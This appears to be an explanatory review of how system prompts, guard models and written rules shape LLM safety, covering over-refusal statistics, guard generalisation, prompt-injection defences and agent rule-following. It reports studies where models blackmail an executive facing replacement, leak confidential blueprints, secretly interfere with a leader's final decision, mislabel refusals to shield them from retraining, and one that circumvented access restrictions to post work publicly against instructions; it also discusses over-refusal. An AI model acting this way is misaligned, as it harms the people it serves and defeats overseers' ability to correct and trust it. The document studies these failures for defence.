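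*PsychoSafe* (2026) reports XSTest results for Qwen3.5-27B with and without a prompt designed to produce psychologically informed refusals. With the prompt, the model refused 78.5% of the dangerous questions, up from 59.0% (39 more questions), but it also refused 24.0% of the harmless ones, up from 13.2% (27 more questions).

Dangerous requests are rare in ordinary use, so the extra false refusals would far outnumber the extra correct ones. The trade-off may still look fair on XSTest, where nearly half the questions are dangerous.

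The same project also fine-tuned the model to refuse in this style. The fine-tuned model wrongly refused 3.6% to 9.2% of the harmless questions, depending on the system prompt. That was fewer than the prompted model refused, but no fine-tuned version increased correct refusals as much as prompting did.

### Better judgement or more caution

A model that refuses dangerous requests more often after its prompt changes may have become better at recognising them, or it may be refusing more requests of every kind. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) distinguish these possibilities in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* with signal detection theory, a method psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty.

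Let $H$ be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and $F$ the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function $z$ turns each share into a distance from 50%, measured in standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

The first quantity, $d'$, measures how well the model's refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones. The second, $c$, measures its bias against refusing, so a lower $c$ means the model refuses more requests, both safe and unsafe.

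A model that refuses 84% of unsafe requests and 16% of safe ones has a $d'$ of 2 and a $c$ of 0. If a new prompt raises those rates to 93% and 31%, $d'$ is still 2 but $c$ falls to −0.5. The model has become more cautious but no better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones. Someone who looked only at the unsafe requests would miss this and call the prompt a success.

The *PsychoSafe* figures are similar. By these formulas, the prompt moved $c$ from 0.44 to −0.04 but raised $d'$ only from 1.34 to 1.50. *XSTest* had earlier found that safety-oriented system prompts can increase both justified and needless refusals, as Gupta and Tanwisuth note.

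Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote 72 system prompts in eight groups based on what each prompt prioritizes, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. Each group contains vague prompts, explicit ones, and explicit ones with instructions for doubtful cases. The researchers tested ten open-weight models with every prompt on 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests.

The prompts changed how readily models refused ($c$) much more than how well they distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones ($d'$). Every model refused more readily under prompts that put refusing first (average $c$ of 0.302) than under prompts that put answering first (0.553). For a model with a typical $d'$ of 2.4, that difference corresponds to refusing about 82% of unsafe requests instead of 74%, and 6.7% of safe ones instead of 4.0%. The group averages for $d'$ all lay between 2.25 and 2.46. The choice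 of model affected $d'$ far more, with values from 0.98 to 3.02 among the ten open-weight models.

Making the prompts more specific didn't solve the problem, as $c$ fell from 0.506 to 0.435 and then to 0.363, while $d'$ hardly changed (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41). This is surprising because some of the most detailed prompts explicitly warned against refusing harmless requests. A developer who writes fuller instructions to get finer judgement may mostly get more refusals.

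A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, classified the study's answers, and it agreed with a human rater on only 69% of a sample. The analysis counts only outright refusals, so a model that met a dangerous request with safe advice was not counted as recognising the danger. Gupta and Tanwisuth also tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but on only 28 to 30 requests each. The set shared by all the models had 20 safe requests, so a single mistake changes the false refusal rate by five percentage points. The pattern is therefore well supported for open-weight models, but the evidence for the strongest models is only suggestive.

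Not every model has to trade one kind of error for the other. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, mostly older ones, without varying the prompt. Their false refusal rates on OR-Bench ranged from 0.26% to 40.70% and had almost no correlation with how often the models complied with harmful requests. Qwen-2.5-7B refused only 0.80% of harmless requests and complied with 0.16% of harmful ones, while Airavata-7B refused 40.70% and complied with 11.70%. Some models distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones much better than others, and Gupta and Tanwisuth's evidence suggests that a system prompt does little to fix a model that does this poorly.

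False refusals can also start outside the system prompt. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces many of them to safety training, in which a model learns to associate refusal with all the wording of harmful requests, including the harmless parts. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, found another cause in systems that look up documents and place them next to the user's question. Harmful text in those documents led models to refuse harmless questions, and the effect depended on how much harmful text there was and how it was arranged. If the home-care assistant looked up accident reports before answering the question about cleaners, the reports could make a refusal more likely.

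## Do input detectors recognise unfamiliar requests?

Pan and colleagues think detectors generalise better than prompts, which is plausible because developers can train a detector on a million labelled requests. But a detector can do well on familiar requests by measuring something that tends to accompany harm, rather than harm itself, and it may then fail on unfamiliar ones.

### From a request to a verdict

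A perplexity filter needs no training on harmful requests. It uses a small language model to measure how improbable a text is, and it blocks any text above a threshold. For a request $x$ of $n$ tokens, perplexity is

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 100 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it had to choose among 100 equally likely ones. Researchers proposed the perplexity filter to catch attacks that contain machine-generated gibberish, which has very high perplexity.

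Perplexity has little to do with meaning. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-2, an early language model, gives a perplexity of 136.60 for "This film is good", 237.38 for "This film is bad" and 1,044.97 for "This film is goodd". A filter with a threshold of 500 would block the misspelled sentence but pass the other two, which have opposite meanings.

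*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) describes an early test of a perplexity filter. The filter caught every machine-optimised attack but let through every plainly worded harmful request in AdvBench. Those requests were certain to pass because the researchers had set the threshold at the highest perplexity in AdvBench. The filter also flagged about one in ten ordinary instructions. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a similar filter did poorly against readable attacks, and warns that code, web addresses and mathematics can cause false alarms.

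*Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 defences, including the filter. One of its test sets had 376 harmful and 10,327 harmless prompts. The paper's figures imply that the filter caught about one harmful prompt and blocked about 1,500 harmless ones.

Guard models with fixed categories are much more versatile. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one family of them, which Alibaba's Qwen team made by fine-tuning its general Qwen3 models on more than 1.19 million examples. The guard receives the conversation and a list of nine categories, which include violence, self-harm and copyright violation. It labels the latest request safe, controversial or unsafe and names the category. Unlike guards that read a policy, it normally applies the same categories for every customer.

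The team created the middle label, "controversial", by training some models to be stricter than others and applying the label to examples on which the models disagreed. An operator can run the guard in strict mode, which blocks controversial requests, or in loose mode, which allows them. The question about cleaners that make toxic gas could plausibly be labelled controversial, in which case only strict mode would block it.

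The strict and loose modes work like two thresholds, and neither is better on every test. The largest guard has an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on the Aegis test, but 68.9 and 82.8 on ToxicChat, which contains real conversations with a chatbot. The report's average of 90.0 over seven English tests uses the better mode for each test. An operator has to choose a mode before the requests arrive, and using either mode throughout gives an average of about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of a competing guard, PolyGuard.

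### Moving the threshold on realistic traffic

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tests a detector, a probe on the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B, that gives each request a score between 0 and 1. On collections of prompts that the probe had not trained on, it caught 71.2% of jailbreaks and blocked 6.8% of harmless requests with a threshold of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.9, it caught 59.5% of jailbreaks and blocked 3.7% of harmless requests.

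Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests and 1% of them are jailbreaks, a share that is probably too high for a home-care service.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks blocked | 712 | 595 |
| Jailbreaks let through | 288 | 405 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 6,732 | 3,663 |
| Share of blocked requests that were jailbreaks | 9.6% | 14.0% |

Raising the threshold lets through 117 more jailbreaks but blocks about 3,000 fewer harmless requests. At either threshold, most blocked users sent harmless requests. Whether the higher threshold is better depends on how much damage a jailbreak can do in the product.

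This is hard to see in Fomin's collection, where 47% of the prompts are malicious. If half of the service's requests were jailbreaks, then at the same error rates, 91% of the requests blocked at the lower threshold would be jailbreaks.

In Zizzo and colleagues' test set, 3.5% of the prompts are harmful, which is closer to the share in ordinary traffic. Granite Guardian 3.0, a guard from IBM, caught 355 of the 376 harmful prompts (94.4%). But only 39.8% of the prompts it flagged were harmful, so it also blocked about 540 harmless ones. Zizzo and colleagues also work at IBM.

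### Ten guards on public and new prompts

The largest reported drop on unfamiliar requests comes from Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. Young tested ten publicly available guard models on a stated total of 1,445 English prompts, 1,300 from published collections and 145 new. The score is accuracy, the share of prompts a guard classified correctly.

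| Guard | Public prompts | New prompts | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 |

Qwen3Guard had the best score on public prompts, but its score fell the most on new ones. Young suspects that its developers fitted it too closely to public test material, or even that some test prompts were in its training data, but acknowledges that the results cannot prove this.

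Young also tested five guards with seven templates, which are the instructions and layout that surround a request when a guard classifies it. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy differed by only 1.0 percentage point between the best and worst template, while ShieldGemma-2B's differed by 20.7 points, from 48.6% to 69.3%. An operator who replaced ShieldGemma's usual template with a plain one could therefore lose a good deal of protection.

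In Young's study, Qwen3Guard was the most stable of the five guards across templates but had the largest gap. This is evidence against Young's suggestion that such stability may indicate how well a guard generalises. Qwen3Guard's verdicts hardly depended on the text around a request, but could still depend on familiar wording inside it.

### What the gap measures

Besides being unfamiliar, Young's new prompts include a smaller share of harmless requests, about 7% (10 of 145) compared with about 38% in the public set. A guard that rarely blocks anything will therefore score worse on the new set, even if it handles unfamiliar requests as well as familiar ones.

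The published figures allow a rough estimate of this effect. Let $s$ be the share of harmless prompts in a set, and let $a$ be a guard's accuracy on one class of prompt over the whole test. If the guard handled each class equally well in both sets, its gap would be

$$(s_{\text{public}} - s_{\text{new}}) \times (a_{\text{harmless}} - a_{\text{harmful}})$$

The first factor is about 0.32. LlamaGuard-3-8B classified 97.3% of harmless prompts correctly but only 21.8% of harmful ones, so the mix alone would produce a gap of about 24 points. Its actual gap was 26. The mix also accounts for about 5 points of Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's 6.5-point gap, but only about 3 points of Qwen3Guard-8B's 57-point gap.

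This estimate assumes 500 harmless public prompts, but the paper's counts are inconsistent. It reports 1,445 prompts, 510 of them harmless, while the rows in its table of sources add up to 1,545, with 610 harmless. The overall accuracies fit 510, so Young probably left out 100 harmless prompts from JailbreakBench, one of the public collections.

Qwen3Guard's drop must therefore come mostly from something other than the mix. But the new prompts also tend to sound like ordinary questions, while many of the public ones state a harmful aim openly. A guard might fail on the new prompts because they are unfamiliar, or because such subtle questions are hard to judge even when familiar. To separate these explanations, a study would also need blunt new prompts and subtle public ones.

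Some of the labels are doubtful too. One of the new prompts asks which household chemicals people should never mix. Young lists it among ten "boundary cases", nearly all of which were labelled "refuse", judging by the error figures. Health departments publish the answer, so a guard that let the prompt through was arguably right. Another prompt asks for a refund after the return period because of a death in the family. A shop's assistant may need to decline, but the request fits none of Qwen3Guard's nine categories.

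Young reports that the people who labelled the new prompts agreed almost perfectly. This shows that they applied the same standard, but the guards' developers may have trained for a different one. Part of the 57 points may therefore reflect disagreement about what a guard should block.

The new set is also small, but its margin of error is about 8 points, so sampling error can't explain a drop of 57 points. Young also expected its styles of attack to succeed. Some of the prompts are more clearly harmful than the doubtful examples, so the result is good evidence that Qwen3Guard's public scores overstate its performance on indirect requests, though it is weak evidence about novelty itself.

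### Why a small gap can mislead

Young recommends judging guards mainly by how well they generalise, and suggests that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B might be a better choice than Qwen3Guard where new attacks are likely. But its accuracy had little room to fall, because over the whole test it correctly classified 49.9% of harmful prompts and 65.7% of harmless ones. In 11.1% of cases it answered the request instead of classifying it, and some of those answers contained the material it should have blocked.

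IBM's other guard in the test, Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B, has a gap almost six times as large as Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's but is probably the better product. It made only four more mistakes on the new prompts and was nearly 29 points more accurate on the public ones.

Young also suggests that smaller guards may generalise better, based partly on the overall scores of LlamaGuard 3, which were 59.9% for the 1B version and 48.4% for the 8B version. But the smaller guard misclassified 35.9% of the harmless prompts, compared with 2.7% for the larger one. About two thirds of the test prompts are harmful, which favours a guard that blocks readily. If only 1% were harmful, the same error rates would give the smaller guard an accuracy of 64% and the larger one 97%, although the larger one would still miss most of the harmful prompts.

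### Do other tests find a gap?

Fomin's study is the closest thing to a replication, although it tests probes instead of ready-made guards. Fomin combined 18 collections of prompts, about 105,000 prompts in all, and evaluated the probes in two ways. The usual way is to split the prompts at random into training and test sets, so that both sets come from the same sources. Fomin's alternative trains on all but one collection and tests on the one left out, then repeats this for each collection.

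The main measure is AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen malicious prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It does not depend on a threshold. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. For the probe on Llama-3.1-8B, AUC was 0.996 with the usual split and 0.912 on collections left out of training. For probes on three other models, AUC fell by between 0.080 and 0.165.

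Results varied widely around the average. Six collections have official test sets, which allows a direct comparison of accuracy. On one of them, leaving the collection out of training reduced accuracy from 94.5% to 69.1%, while on another it made almost no difference (97.9% against 96.7%). Results also depended on which model the probe reads. One collection of attacks on agents was entirely absent from training, yet the Llama probe caught 98.9% of its prompts, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

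Zizzo and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern in small text classifiers they trained themselves. The best of them, based on DeBERTa, caught 96.3% of harmful prompts from familiar collections and 91.0% from new ones. By their figures, its false alarms rose proportionally more, from about 0.4% of harmless prompts in familiar collections to about 3% in new ones.

These losses are much smaller than Qwen3Guard's 57 points, though the studies used different detectors and measures, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Still, Fomin and Zizzo et al. changed the source of the prompts without deliberately making them subtler, which suggests that difficulty and labelling account for much of the largest gap Young found. The losses in *AdaGuard*'s comparison of policy-reading guards are also in this lower range.

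Qwen3Guard's own report does not establish whether the detector recognises unfamiliar requests. All seven of its English tests for requests come from public collections, and the report includes no test on a source that the developers withheld entirely from training. High scores on these tests could therefore reflect good judgement or familiarity.

It can be hard to tell whether a prompt is new to a guard. Young classes JailbreakBench as a public collection, and the guards made relatively few mistakes on it. *GuardNet* (2026) uses 200 prompts from the same collection as a blind test, on the grounds that none of the compared detectors had trained on them. The paper's own detector scores nearly perfectly on a test that partly overlaps with public data, but its AUC on the blind test is only 0.747. A widely used detector from the company Protect AI scored perfectly on the overlapping test but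 did worse than *GuardNet*'s on the blind one. The paper treats this as evidence of memorisation.

### Learning the wrong cue

A detector can fail on new requests without having memorised old ones. It may instead have learned a shortcut, which is a feature that happened to predict the right label during training but has no necessary connection with it. Eleven of Fomin's 17 test collections are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a detector can often classify a prompt by recognising its source. Fomin trained another classifier to identify the source from the model's activations, and it was right 96.6% of the time.

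Fomin then looked at the 50 features that most influenced one version of the Llama probe. Fourteen of them lost at least half of their weight, or reversed direction, when some collection was left out of the training data. But removing all 14 barely changed the AUC, because other features compensated for them. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested for shortcuts more directly by using only harmless requests. It mostly studied models fine-tuned to resist prompt injection, which is text that tries to override the developer's instructions. These models refuse requests themselves, without a separate detector, so these results apply to detectors only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close because both the models and detectors learn from examples labelled as attacks or as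 harmless.

One shortcut was to reject requests based on their position in the prompt. Li and colleagues put two unrelated exam questions in a single prompt. A Llama 3 model with a defence called StruQ refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. Without the defence, the rates were 0.5% and 4%. The attacks in the training data often came late in the prompt, and the model had apparently learned to reject anything there. To some extent this is what the developers wanted, since an injected instruction is often an extra task after the legitimate one. But it also means that a user who asks two things at once may get only one answer.

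The second shortcut was relying on particular words. For this one, Li and colleagues also tested five separate detectors. They used 113 harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks, such as "override". Protect AI's detector rejected 53.9% of them, compared with 13.8% of ordinary harmless prompts. Lakera Guard rejected 58.5% and 9.1%, respectively.

Li and colleagues describe increases of this size as the effect of inserting a single trigger word, but the two groups contained different prompts. A fairer comparison comes from their other test, in which they removed the trigger words from the same 113 prompts:

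| Detector | Rejected with trigger words | Rejected without them |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI v2 | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The words account for most of the rejections by Protect AI's detector and Prompt Guard 2, but for few of Lakera Guard's. Deepset's detector rejected nearly every prompt, with or without the words. So some detectors react to isolated words, but others reject these prompts for reasons the test doesn't show.

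The evidence for the third shortcut, unfamiliar topics, is weaker. Models with either defence scored lower on three tests of science, general knowledge and mathematics, subjects that are rare in the defences' training data. With StruQ, Llama 3's average accuracy fell from 31.6% to 12.8%. But Li and colleagues did not compare familiar topics with unfamiliar ones. They measured correct answers, not refusals, so the training may instead have made the models worse at reasoning.

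Developers try to prevent these problems. Qwen3Guard's training data pairs harmful requests with harmless ones of the same form, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake, so that the guard cannot rely on the shared words. Li and colleagues recommend more examples of this kind, but nobody has shown how much such examples help on requests from a new source. Fomin tried seven other remedies, including giving some training examples more weight and removing the directions in the activations that identify a collection. The best improved average accuracy on unfamiliar collections by 0.7 points, and the worst reduced it by 1.75.

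## Do written rules hold for agents that use tools?

When a chatbot breaks a rule, the user can still ignore its bad answer, but an agent may already have sent the email or deleted the file. Suppose the home-care service lets its assistant read clients' records and send messages, but instructs it in the system prompt never to email anyone outside the company.

A rule about tool use is harder for a model to follow than a rule about answers. Software adds the result of every tool call to the model's input, so the rule is soon far back in the text. Emails and web pages enter the same input, where a stranger's instructions are text just like the operator's. An assistant can also cause harm that nobody requested. For example, if a colleague asks it to "let the family know", it might send a client's medical details to an outsider.

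### Rules at the far end of a long task

*Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) describes the problem for a robot arm with a written rule to avoid an obstacle. By the time the arm gets close to the obstacle, the model's input has grown to tens of thousands of tokens, and the rule is near the beginning. URIAL's examples lost much of their effect by the second question of a conversation, and an agent may go through hundreds of steps.

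Whether a written rule holds seems to depend on its type. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, ran 4,416 trials on 12 models and found that compliance with prohibitions fell as conversations grew, while compliance with requirements did not. Mistral Large 3 obeyed its prohibitions 73% of the time at the fifth turn and 33% at the sixteenth, but it met its requirements every time. This may be because a model can copy its own earlier compliance with a requirement, whereas obeying a prohibition leaves nothing to copy. An operator who sees the assistant still signing every message with the required reference number may wrongly assume that it is keeping the other rules too. Repeating the rules early enough restored compliance without retraining.

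An agent can also lose a rule altogether when its history outgrows the context window, because software usually replaces the history with a summary. *Governance Decay* (2026) reports tests on seven model families in which agents that had reliably refused a forbidden action performed it once a summary had left out the rule. Since the rule was no longer in their input, the agents were not disobeying it.

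Better prompting can correct much of this. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) proposes putting the relevant rule back into the most recent part of the context, although it also adds a fixed check before each action.

### Agent-SafetyBench

The most detailed early test of agents is *Agent-SafetyBench* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2024), which has 2,000 cases in 349 simulated environments, such as an email account or a city's control system. In one case, a user asks for the current infection rate. The agent has one tool that fetches a figure and another that checks the source. An agent that reports the figure without checking the source spreads misinformation, although the user asked for nothing harmful.

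A fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model judged whether each run was safe. It agreed with human labels on 91.5% of 200 sampled runs, so small differences between agents mean little. These are the shares of safe runs:

| Agent | All cases | Cases with tools | Cases without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3-Opus | 59.8% | 53.2% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 36.9% | 72.5% |
| Llama3.1-405B | 35.4% | 24.0% | 79.6% |
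| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.8% | 13.5% | 38.9% |
| Average of 16 agents | 38.5% | 30.4% | 68.4% |

No agent scored above 60%. All did worse with tools than without, even though most of the tool cases contained no jailbreak. The models' ability to refuse dangerous requests evidently did not carry over to recognizing dangerous actions.

Zhang and colleagues then wrote two defence prompts. The shorter one listed ten ways agents fail, such as ignoring a known restriction or inventing missing details, and told the agent to avoid them. The longer one added descriptions and examples. Neither helped weak models such as Qwen2.5-7B. Stronger models improved somewhat, but Claude-3.5-Sonnet, which had scored 59.4% without a defence prompt, stayed below 70% even with the longer one.

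The test favored the prompts in one respect, because Zhang and colleagues had drawn up the list of failures from the same 2,000 cases, so the prompts warned about exactly the kinds of failure being tested. But the warnings were general, and a specific rule such as "never switch off the fire alarms" might have worked better. All the models are from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

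### Telling a model not to blackmail

*Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, 2025) tested much more specific rules. Its researchers gave 16 models the role of "Alex", an agent that reads a fictional company's email and can send messages without approval. In the main version, the system prompt gave Alex the goal of serving American interests. Alex then learned from the emails that the company was changing direction, that an executive planned to replace Alex that day, and that the executive was having an affair. In another scenario, Alex could leak defence blueprints to a competitor.

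Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96% of 100 runs and leaked the blueprints in 96%. The researchers then added three rules to the system prompt, prohibiting the model from jeopardising human safety, spreading details of personal affairs or using them as leverage, and disclosing confidential information outside the company. Blackmail fell to 37% and leaks to 75%. The rules prevented about three in five of the blackmail attempts but only about one in five of the leaks, even though they described both acts almost exactly.

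The models probably did not forget the rules, since they often acknowledged in their written reasoning that an action was unethical before taking it. The prompt also contained a goal that conflicted with the prohibitions, and the choice of goal had a large effect of its own. In a leak scenario without the threat of replacement or the added rules, Claude Opus 4 leaked in 84% of runs when its goal was individual autonomy and in 2% when its goal was to put ethical principles first. Rewording a strong goal may help as much as adding a prohibition, but the experiments did not compare the two directly.

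These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. The researchers revised the scenarios to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave, closed off the harmless alternatives and put the important facts next to each other. In control versions with no threat and no conflict over goals, the only harmful act was a single leak by Llama 4 Maverick. Anthropic knew of no such behavior in real use. The experiment measures how much a prohibition helps when a model has a strong reason to break it, and the prohibition was not enough to prevent harmful behavior by Claude Opus 4.

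### The same test on newer models

A 2026 forum post, *From 8B to Frontier*, repeats the experiment on 22 models from nine developers, with 100 runs in each condition. Its safety condition adds only the rule against jeopardising human safety, which doesn't mention blackmail.

| Model | Blackmail without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 95% | 10% |
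| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 85% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 72% | 74% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% |

One sentence nearly stopped the behaviour in some models but had no effect on another, and results differed even among models from the same developer. Its effect also depended on the type of harm. It cut DeepSeek V4 Pro's leaks from 54% to 12%, a much larger relative drop than for blackmail, whereas Anthropic's rules had worked better against blackmail than against leaks. Prompts can also increase harmful behaviour. V4 Pro leaked in every run when the system prompt called all strategies acceptable.

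The newest Claude and GPT models in the test scored 0% or 1% in every condition, even when they were told in the prompt that no human would review their actions. Those scores leave almost nothing for a written rule to improve, so they must come from changes in the models themselves.

These models may have improved partly because they recognise the test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the scenario as a well-known test in its answers. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%, which is still far below Claude Opus 4's 96%.

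Lynch and colleagues also found new failures in scenarios that models had not encountered before. In one, a project leader had made a final decision to run an AI experiment that the agent objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, secretly in 11 of them. The researchers were searching for failures and adapted the scenario to particular models, so the rate doesn't carry over to everyday work.

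Another of their experiments supports careful wording, although it involved a single answer and no tools. Models had to label whether another model had followed its operator's instructions, when it had in fact refused on ethical grounds. The prompt explained that developers would use the label "non-compliant" to train such refusals away. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. A stricter definition, which counted any refusal as non-compliance whatever the reason, cut this to 6.7% and raised the share of correct labels to 92.2%. Claude Mythos Preview's wrong labels also fell, from 85.6% to 6.7%, but it gave no valid label in 75.6% of cases, mostly because it declined the task.

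### Instructions hidden in the data

An agent also has to distinguish its operator's rules from instructions in the material it reads. Many developers handle this with a template that marks where the outside data begins and ends or repeats the real task after the data. *PromptSleuth* (Wang, Zhang and Gu, 2025) tested four such templates at three levels of difficulty. The easy level contains known attacks, the medium level adds newer kinds, and the hard level mixes attacks with several legitimate tasks.

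At the easy level, the templates flagged no harmless prompts. At the medium level, they flagged every harmless prompt but missed 88% to 99% of the attacks. At the hard level, they flagged 83% to 90% of harmless prompts and missed 31% to 38% of attacks.

These figures are strange because a defence that flags every harmless prompt but at most 12% of attacks does worse than a coin toss. Reversing its output would make it a good detector. Weak templates would explain the missed attacks, but not why harmless prompts are flagged more often than attacks, so part of the collapse may come from how the test turns a template's effect into an alarm. The decline is more believable for PromptArmor, a defence that uses a language model to check the input, which missed 3.7% of attacks at the easy level, 12% at medium and 35% at hard.

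Wang and colleagues are also promoting a rival method, in which a language model summarises the operator's task and the tasks in the input, then raises an alarm if any of them are unrelated. On their own test, the method with GPT-5-mini missed less than 0.1% of attacks and flagged less than 0.1% of harmless prompts. On AgentDojo, an existing test for agents, it missed 3.4% of attacks and flagged 2.4% of harmless prompts. The method is itself a written prompt for a general model, and its accuracy depends on that model's ability. With GPT-4.1-mini, it flagged 14.5% of the harmless prompts in their own test. Many of the attacks in that test arrive in the user's message instead of in tool results, so the test is only indirect evidence about agents.

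### A public post against instructions

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a failure on a task that was not designed as a moral dilemma. In an internal evaluation, a model built for long tasks worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions were to submit work on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions. It spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access, then submitted its work publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen and used the method.

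The text that competed with OpenAI's instruction was ordinary documentation for the task, and no attacker was involved, so a filter for malicious content would have found nothing.

This incident shows that a plain written restriction, backed by a technical barrier, failed at least once with a capable model doing legitimate work. We can't estimate a failure rate from it without a count of the tasks on which the model followed its instructions. The cause is also unclear. The model may have lost track of the restriction, taken the contest's rules as part of its assignment, or put the goal ahead of the restriction. Restating the restriction might help if the model lost track of it, but probably not if the model put the goal first.

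OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training a model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. This supports the view that rules become dependable through training, but OpenAI published no figures.

### Checks outside the prompt

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, found that every defence relying on the model to protect itself eventually failed under persistent testing, while a fixed check on the model's outputs did not fail. Some agent developers have also stopped relying on the prompt alone. The robot system, for example, stores the obstacle's position outside the conversation and checks the route before the arm moves, so the model doesn't need to remember the rule.

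OpenAI paused internal use of its model and added a monitor that evaluates each run as a whole, much as Anthropic's classifiers evaluate whole exchanges. The monitor can pause the run and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated the ones they missed as low severity.

Fixed checks work only for rules that software can test. The home-care service can have its email program reject any address outside the company, and no summary or stray instruction in the agent's context will change that. Software can't easily test whether a message uses someone's private affairs as leverage, so a model has to judge that, either the agent itself or a monitor watching it.

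## Does naming a country in the prompt change a model's values?

Software can check where an email is going, but not whether its advice suits the family that receives it. Suppose the home-care service expands to Jordan, and a woman there asks the assistant whether her elderly father should move in with her or into a care home. Neither answer is dangerous, but families in Jordan and Finland might expect different advice. The easiest way to adapt the assistant is cultural prompting, in which a developer tells a model to answer as a person from a named country would.

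Researchers usually test cultural prompting with surveys of values, because they already have answers from people in many countries. These surveys don't measure whether a model's judgements of harm follow local norms and laws.

### From survey answers to a distance

The World Values Survey covers 120 countries and territories and asks about subjects such as religion, trust and authority. Ten of its questions provide the coordinates for the Inglehart-Welzel map, on which every country is a point. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance of diversity and concern for the environment. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular values. A researcher can put the same ten questions to a model $m$ and plot its answers too. The model's cultural bias relative to a country $c$ is the distance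 between their points:

$$d(m,c) = \sqrt{(x_m - x_c)^2 + (y_m - y_c)^2}$$

The main alternative is a 24-question survey by Geert Hofstede and Michael Minkov, which scores countries on six dimensions. Each dimension combines the average answers to four questions. Indulgence, for example, is

$$\text{IVR} = 35(m_{12} - m_{11}) + 40(m_{17} - m_{16}) + C$$

where the four averages come from questions about moderation, time for fun, freedom to do what one wants, and happiness. The constant $C$ moves the scores into a convenient range. The distance between a model and a country is the sum of the differences on all six dimensions, ignoring their signs.

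Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, gave this survey to six models. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) The table shows GPT-5's distance from the United States in English, with no country in the prompt and with a prompt that called the model "an average person from the United States".

| Dimension | US score | GPT-5, no country | Difference | GPT-5, US prompt | Difference |
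|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance (acceptance of hierarchy) | 40 | 22.50 | 17.50 | 5.75 | 34.25 |
| Individualism | 91 | 85.00 | 6.00 | 86.75 | 4.25 |
| Masculinity (competition over care) | 62 | 65.75 | 3.75 | 64.00 | 2.00 |
| Uncertainty avoidance (preference for clear rules) | 46 | 26.25 | 19.75 | 23.75 | 22.25 |
| Long-term orientation | 26 | 45.25 | 19.25 | 44.00 | 18.00 |
| Indulgence | 68 | 78.50 | 10.50 | 108.00 | 40.00 |
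| **Total distance** | | | **76.75** | | **120.75** |

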